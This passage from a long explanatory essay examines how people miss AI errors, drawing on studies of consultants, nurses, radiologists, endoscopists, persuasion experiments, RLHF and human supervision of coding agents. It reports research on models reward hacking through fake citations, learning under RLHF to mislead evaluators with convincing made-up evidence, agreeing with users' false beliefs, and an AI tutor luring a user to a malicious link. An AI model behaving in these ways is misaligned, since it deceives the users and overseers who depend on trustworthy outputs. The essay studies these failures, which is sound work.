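Only one task was beyond the frontier, and the researchers designed it to be there. The experiment therefore shows that skilled people can be misled on work they know well, but not how often consultants face such tasks. The gains and losses also can't be added together, because the other tasks were graded for quality and this one for a single right answer. A firm would need to know how much of its work resembles the brand case to tell whether GPT-4 made its advice better or worse overall.

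The experiment compared consultants with AI to consultants without it, and everyone who had AI used the same version of GPT-4. The drop from 84% therefore doesn't show whether more capable AI is more dangerous, though people often cite it as evidence that it is. A weaker model's analysis might have been so poor that consultants ignored it, in which case GPT-4's greater ability caused the drop. Or they might have trusted the weaker model just as much. A stronger model might have found the details in the interviews and got the case right, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve.

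They also quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models improve fastest in subjects where answers can be checked automatically during training. If so, the frontier will stay jagged as models improve. Researchers could test whether this makes a stronger model less safe by giving consultants either an old or a new model and the same mix of cases, including some that only the new model can solve and some that neither can. The result would depend on whether the new model's success on the first kind led consultants to stop checking its answers on the second.

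## Wrong answers that people find convincing

The experiment with consultants doesn't show why they accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation. They spent less time on the case, so some may have checked less, like the recruiters who put in less effort with a better algorithm. Others may have read GPT-4's analysis closely and believed it. If more capable models write better arguments for wrong answers, the miss rate could rise even among people who check as carefully as before.

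### Why training can reward answers that look right

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards right answers only to the extent that raters can recognise them. Raters who can't check everything have to judge an answer partly by how it looks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, though a wrong answer can also be long, formal and full of citations.

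Made-up references fit this pattern especially well, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires looking up the sources, and developers who collect ratings tend to skip that step because it is expensive. A model can then be rated as highly for inventing a court case as for citing a real one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

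### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. The study used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

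For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
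|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Approval rose, but the models were barely more accurate. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

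The evaluators tried just as hard after RLHF, but the outputs changed. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

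In the joint failure rate, the models' error rate q stayed about the same, while m, the share of errors that people missed, rose by half or more. The models would have needed to make 33% to 38% fewer errors to keep the number of uncaught errors from rising. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

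However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

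This criticism makes the experiment poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. It is still evidence about the evaluators, since the bugs affected how the models learned rather than how people judged their answers. Even when evaluators have a financial incentive to be correct and use all the time they have, they can miss errors at very different rates for two models that are about equally accurate.

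### Answers from a model that is almost always wrong

People will also accept a wrong answer that comes with hardly any argument. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could see a brief answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time, probably because few people write about such details online. The researchers chose questions the model got wrong so that, if people with AI declined less often, sensible reliance on an accurate tool could not explain the difference.

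When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2% right, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also less likely to admit they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI.

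Small payments for accuracy reduced the harm from the AI's wrong answers but didn't come close to undoing it. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the confidence experiment, people with these incentives were still nearly twice as confident with AI as without it (73.5 against 37.7). But they asked the AI for help less often than people without incentives, and their accuracy with AI was 17% rather than 10%. Incentives raised accuracy by similar amounts in the other two experiments. In the last of the three, which showed the AI's answer whether or not people wanted it, people with incentives declined 7% of the questions and got 79% wrong. Without AI, they declined 39% and got 34% wrong.

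The model in these experiments was nearly always wrong, which is an extreme case, and participants were not warned about it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Better models, such as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on one of the six questions but were often right on the other five. Someone who followed their answers would probably have done better than the people without AI. The experiments show how much harm a weak model can do when people trust it, which is, if anything, a reason to want a stronger one.

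People can learn to distrust such a model if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. They measured how often the model persuaded people in a fifth conversation, after it had argued for only right or only wrong answers in the first four. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

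### Suggestions from an unsure model

Users are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they can check the answer for themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, when GPT-5-mini's confidence in its answer was low, 77% of participants adopted its suggestion if it was right, and 61% did if it was wrong.

On questions the model got right, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% when working alone to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy was 19.3% without help and 24.6% with it, which isn't a significant difference. The second of the model's two candidate answers was sometimes right, and most people would have got these questions wrong anyway, much as endoscopists who missed an AI's error had usually made the mistake before seeing its output. So even when people often adopt a model's wrong answers, those answers may not have done much harm.

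The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing people to the relevant part of a long text. They misled people most on tedious questions, such as long nested logical expressions, where accepting the suggestion saved a lot of work. It is hard to tell whether people were persuaded or were avoiding effort, because people will accept a less convincing answer if checking it is unpleasant enough.

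The researchers also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and asking people mainly about the parts where the model was unsure. This stopped the model's wrong answers from swaying people, but it also removed the benefit of its right ones. The method failed completely on tasks that involved spotting deceptive AI. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

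### Model size and training for persuasion

None of these experiments varied the model's capability. Studies of political persuasion did, and they suggest that a model's size affects its persuasiveness less than its training does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. In most conversations, the model was instructed to change the person's view on a political issue. The researchers measured the change in people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

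To isolate the effect of size, one study gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model made it 1.8 points more persuasive. The larger models also made a higher share of accurate claims. The study found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained in their own ways.

The newer of two GPT-4o versions thought to be the same size was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers then trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the reward model, a model with only 8 billion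 parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but their accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to remove many of the false claims without making a model less convincing when it is right.

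A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including championship debaters. Debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was 0.05. Most of the effect on opinions had faded 5 to 10 months later, but someone who relies on a wrong answer often acts on it the same day.

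Political questions mostly have no right answer, and the researchers told these models to persuade, whereas a model answering a medical question isn't told to. The studies are better evidence that people respond to the number of claims than that stronger models make their mistakes sound more convincing. To test the point about stronger models directly, researchers could take questions that an old and a new model both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with models before and after RLHF, and count how often people accept each model's answer.

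A stronger model's mistakes might also be harder to notice because people would make them too. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, across 38 models, a theory of human reasoning tended to predict a larger share of the stronger models' logical errors. The correlation was 0.36, so a model's strength accounts for only about 13% of the variation in that share. Stronger models could still make fewer of these errors if they make fewer errors overall, and the result doesn't show whether people overlook them.

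Developers can also make a model more appealing without making it more capable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer in a warmer style. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on tests of factual knowledge, medical reasoning, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, they rose by 11 points. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

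Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed for most of the models, so a developer who looked only at those could miss the problem. Training two of the models to sound colder, with the same method and conversations, produced little or no loss of accuracy, so warmth itself probably caused the errors. The study tested models rather than people, so it doesn't show how many of the extra errors users would catch. But users who already hold a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, are poorly placed to correct a model that agrees with them.

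### When a more convincing model helps

A more capable model should also explain its right answers better, and it has fewer wrong ones to be convincing about. The formula for the joint failure rate shows when this is enough to make the system safer. Suppose a new model is exactly as accurate as the old one but more convincing, so that people accept a further share d of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong. The miss rate m rises by d, and the share of correct outputs that people spoil, o, falls by d. The joint failure rate changes by

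q·d − (1 − q)·d = (2q − 1)·d

If persuasion makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, the joint failure rate falls whenever the model is wrong less than half the time. For example, if the model's error rate q is 10% and people accept both kinds of answer 20 percentage points more often, the joint failure rate falls by 16 points. People who reject a lot of good advice, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did, have the most to gain from a persuasive model.

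A careful checker has much less to gain from a more convincing model, because o, the share of correct outputs the checker spoils, is already low and can't fall below zero. Suppose a lawyer uses a model that is wrong 5% of the time, misses 20% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. If a more convincing model with the same error rate raises the miss rate to 65%, the extra missed errors add 2.25 percentage points to the joint failure rate. Even if the lawyer stops spoiling correct outputs entirely, the rate falls by only 0.95 points.

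Accepting a wrong output can be much worse than rejecting a right one. Suppose a fraction q of a model's outputs are wrong, and people become more likely to accept its outputs, by the same amount for right and wrong ones. This change does harm overall only if accepting a wrong output is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as rejecting a right one. That threshold is 9 times for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 49 times for one that is wrong 2% of the time. So the more accurate a model is, the safer it is for people to find it convincing, though a single fatal mistake could easily outweigh 49 needless delays.

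The reply would be even stronger if true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. There is some evidence for this, since people adopted GPT-5-mini's right suggestions 16 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. But Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that true answers have an advantage, and it appeared when people were already very confident in their own answer. Their questions may have made the truth unusually hard to defend. In a trial run, people choosing between the two possible answers were right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

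## Nurses, radiologists and endoscopists working with AI

A nurse who checks on a healthy patient because of an AI's false alarm loses a few minutes, but one who believes a false "low risk" label may reach a dying patient too late. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, designed an experiment to measure the effects of accurate and misleading AI predictions on nurses' judgement separately.

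In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed the vital signs and lab results of ten past intensive care patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls the study one of the largest human experiments of its kind.

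Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations that marked relevant data, and with both. The AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, depending on the patient.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, according to the researchers' article in AI Frontiers. These percentages compare scores based on the concern ratings, not rates of wrong diagnoses.

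The nurses and the algorithm had seemed to complement each other, because the algorithm struggled with patients whom nurses judged easily on their own. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. The researchers' further analyses suggest that this happened because nurses couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, not because they were complacent or made too little effort.

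Adding annotations to explain the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Annotations shown without predictions had a similar but weaker effect.

Another experiment varied both the correctness of an AI's advice and the type of explanation that came with it. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, when the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with a "local" explanation, which concerns the particular image, and 85.3% of the time with a "global" one, which concerns how the system reaches its decisions more generally. Neither kind protected them from wrong advice. When the AI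 was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Compared with global explanations, local ones therefore raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. If those differences are reliable, doctors do better overall with local explanations unless the AI is wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

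### How rare the bad predictions must be

The nursing figures give a rough idea of how rare bad predictions must be for the gains to outweigh the losses. Let G be the gain when the AI is most correct, L the loss when it is most misleading, and p the share of patients for whom it is misleading. If every prediction is one or the other, the average change in performance is (1 − p)·G − p·L. This is positive when

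p < G / (G + L)

With the smallest gain and the largest loss (53% and 120%), nurses would do better on average with the AI only if p, the share of patients about whom it badly misled them, were below 31%. With the largest gain and the smallest loss (67% and 96%), p would have to be below 41%. So nurses would still do better on average if the AI badly misled them about a quarter of their patients.

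That threshold is surprisingly lenient, but it falls quickly if losses are weighted more heavily than gains. If each point of lost performance does ten times as much harm as a gained point does good, the less favourable threshold drops from 31% to 4%, and at a hundred times as much harm it drops to 0.4%. The estimate may also be too high, because the AI performed poorly on patients whom nurses judged well on their own, and losing 120% of a high score is worse than losing 120% of an average one.

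Suppose an upgrade halves the share of misleading predictions from 20% to 10%. If nurses respond to good and bad predictions as before, their average gain rises from 18% to 36%, using the less favourable figures again. To cancel that improvement, the loss on the remaining bad predictions would have to grow from 120% to 293%. Nobody knows how much more the rare errors of a more reliable AI would mislead nurses, because the experiment varied the quality of the advice from patient to patient and gave no group of nurses a better algorithm.

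### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State researchers call their method joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge increases. Testers choose cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, have people work through them with and without the AI, and plot joint performance against difficulty. A developer can then see whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Morey and Rayo call a tendency to collapse "brittleness."

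A curve can distinguish between tools that have the same average effect. Suppose one tool improves nurses' performance by 10% for every patient. Another improves it by 40% for four patients in five and worsens it by 110% for the fifth. Both have an average gain of 10%, but a hospital might accept only the first.

The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone because it needs people with the right training. It also needs enough cases. Rayo says the team is highly confident in its findings because the study had 462 participants, while most of its earlier studies had 20 to 30. But all the participants judged the same ten patients, so the worst part of the curve depends on very few cases. Ohio State University also presents the curve as a way to predict performance in untested conditions, which seems optimistic with so few cases.

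Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes, so a hospital can't simply assign its most experienced staff to supervise it. The nursing experiment alone would be weak evidence for their claim, since only 12 participants were licensed nurses.

### Radiologists who count evidence twice

Even a prediction that isn't badly wrong can make a clinician less accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Some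 radiologists read the same patient with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the AI's prediction changed their judgement.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists, so accuracy here means agreement with experts rather than with a definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

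The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The AI also helped when they had been unsure themselves and hurt when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

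Extra information shouldn't make people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they know. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(final odds) = b·log(AI evidence) + d·log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI evidence is the probability of the AI's prediction if the finding is present divided by the probability of that prediction if it is absent. Someone who combines the two correctly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only evidence from the AI that they don't already have.

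The radiologists departed from this in two ways. First, they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading (b was 0.26 and d was 0.88), which the researchers call automation neglect. This bias alone wouldn't make anyone worse off, because a person who underreacts to good evidence still moves in the right direction. The harm came from the second bias, signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

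Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that this patient has it. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as a second opinion will raise the estimate, to about 40% with the weights above. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which means recommending follow-up when the probability is above 33%. A radiologist with that threshold would now recommend follow-up, even though the AI added no evidence.

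Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The AI did better alone when it was confident that a finding was absent, while radiologists did better alone when the AI was unsure. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggests other remedies, such as training radiologists to reason about probabilities or training the AI to focus on information radiologists don't already use. The right remedy may depend on the job, because in a related fact-checking experiment people's main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement.

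The AI's confidence varied from one patient to the next, but all the radiologists used the same algorithm, so the study doesn't compare a stronger model with a weaker one. A more accurate model would probably give fewer uncertain predictions, which were the harmful ones, so an upgrade would help if radiologists kept responding to each kind of prediction as they did in the study.

Clinicians can change how they use a tool over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of AI-flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

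The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to check them less carefully. If 20% of the flags were wrong, for example, radiologists who rejected 12% of all flags would have accepted at least two in five of the wrong ones. Patient mortality didn't change, although the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but a small rise in wrong diagnoses might not measurably raise mortality.

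### Endoscopists on days without AI

Clinicians who rely on AI may also lose some of the skill they need to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in Poland.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the four Polish centres in the study introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

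Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about six per 100 colonoscopies in both periods.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review of the study, the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou points out that the patients differed between the periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The second period had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the drop. But the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

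Three months is also a short time in which to lose skills built up over an average of 28 years. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that exposure to AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have lost not the ability to recognise an adenoma but good habits, which they might recover quickly.

Either way, the miss rate among adenomas the AI overlooks would rise. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 adenomas, and a doctor who would find 60% of adenomas unaided looks for the other 10. She finds 6 and misses 4. If her unaided detection falls by a fifth, about the relative drop in Poland, she misses 5.2, so her miss rate rises from 40% to 52%. An upgraded AI that overlooks only 5 adenomas would more than make up for this, because she would miss 2.6 instead of 4. But on a day when the AI isn't working, she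 would miss 52 of the 100 instead of 40.

A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

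| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it. However, the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The result for experienced doctors is more informative, and it is compatible with a small decline but not easily with one as large as in Poland.

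The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But most hospitals that buy AI will keep using it, so the Polish situation may be closer to normal practice.

Other studies have found that skills persist or improve. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a study of 53 endoscopists over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, those who already found many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. None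 of these colonoscopy studies compared a stronger AI with a weaker one, so they can't show whether better AI causes more loss of skill.

### Medical trials in which AI helped

In most medical studies, clinicians do better with AI than without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published research, reports positive results in 76 of 87 such comparisons. Journals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so the true share could be lower.

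Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may exist because doctors in the comparison groups were used to AI and did worse without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing which of those doctors had used AI before.

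The benefit isn't universal. Zhou's hospital tried one system for three months, saw no significant improvement and stopped using it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports a similar result from a randomised trial at expert centres in patients with an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Together with the Norwegian results, this suggests that AI helps less when the doctor is already skilled.

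Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer. An American study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found bowel cancer in 0.11% of patients between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. That is about one fewer cancer per 1,000 patients, but other aspects of care could have improved between the two periods. The records also look incomplete, because they show advanced adenomas in fewer than 0.2% of colonoscopies, while the Polish doctors found about six per 100.

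The strongest evidence of better outcomes comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN, a hospital warning system, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. NVIDIA, whose graphics cards the developers used, reports that the trial covered more than 60,000 patients and that the system reduced the risk of death by more than 35%. It also shortened the average hospital stay by over half a day. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* says the system can predict a patient's decline up to 42 hours earlier than the usual methods.

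Unlike the AI in the Ohio State experiment, CONCERN bases its hourly risk score on how nurses behave. They check more often on patients they are worried about, and the system detects these changes in their records. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, this makes the nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. A nurse who took a high score as independent confirmation would be counting her own worry twice, just as the radiologists counted the X-ray twice. But a doctor who hasn't seen the patient since morning learns something new from the score.

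## People supervising AI agents and reviewing their code

Unlike a radiologist working with AI, who judges one prediction at a time, a person supervising an AI agent oversees a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. The supervisor can approve each action before it happens, watch a sample of the work and step in when something looks wrong, or wait and review the result. Programmers usually review results as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program.

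Consider a programmer who has time to check 180 actions a day, picks them at random and catches every error among them. An older agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. It makes four errors, and on average 0.4 of them escape review. A newer agent gets only 0.5% wrong but takes 2,000 actions a day. It makes ten errors, and about nine escape review. If an agent takes N actions, a share q of them are wrong and the person checks K, the number of unreviewed errors is

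q·(N − K)

Some of this increase comes from the newer agent doing more work. But the rate of unreviewed errors also rose, from 2 per 1,000 actions to about 4.6, because the share of actions that went unchecked rose from 10% to 91%. The newer agent makes errors one-quarter as often as the old one, but it would have to make them one-ninth as often to keep the rate at 2 per 1,000.

The programmer can catch many more errors by choosing which actions to check. If the 180 riskiest-looking actions contain eight of the ten errors, the programmer misses only two, or 1 per 1,000 actions. Many errors do no harm, because the agent corrects them or a later test fails. The most dangerous errors are those that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% of those actions appeared irreversible.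 At that rate, the newer agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, and the programmer could check them all if they could tell which ones they were.

In the same data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and can't see any checks that customers carry out elsewhere.

### Approving actions one at a time

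Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are safe and should be approved.

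Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

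The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do the job badly. Still, the miss rate on clearly dangerous commands was 86%, so real programmers could do much better and still miss many of them.

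If people already miss 86% of dangerous commands, the miss rate can't rise much further, which weakens the argument that a better agent would do harm by making people complacent. If a better agent made the same number of requests but proposed more than 14% fewer dangerous commands, fewer of them would be approved even if users stopped reading.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because they want something different, not because they found an error, but they appear to be reading the plans.

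Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

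This is some evidence against the idea that people stop supervising an agent they have come to trust. However, people who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure the share of errors people catch. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

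People may come to trust an agent more even when the model hasn't improved. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes are what one would hope for from a better agent. But a success rate mostly reflects whether the agent finished the job, so it could rise even if rare, harmful mistakes became more common.

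### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

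The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, and the typical one grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and review changed a lot.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
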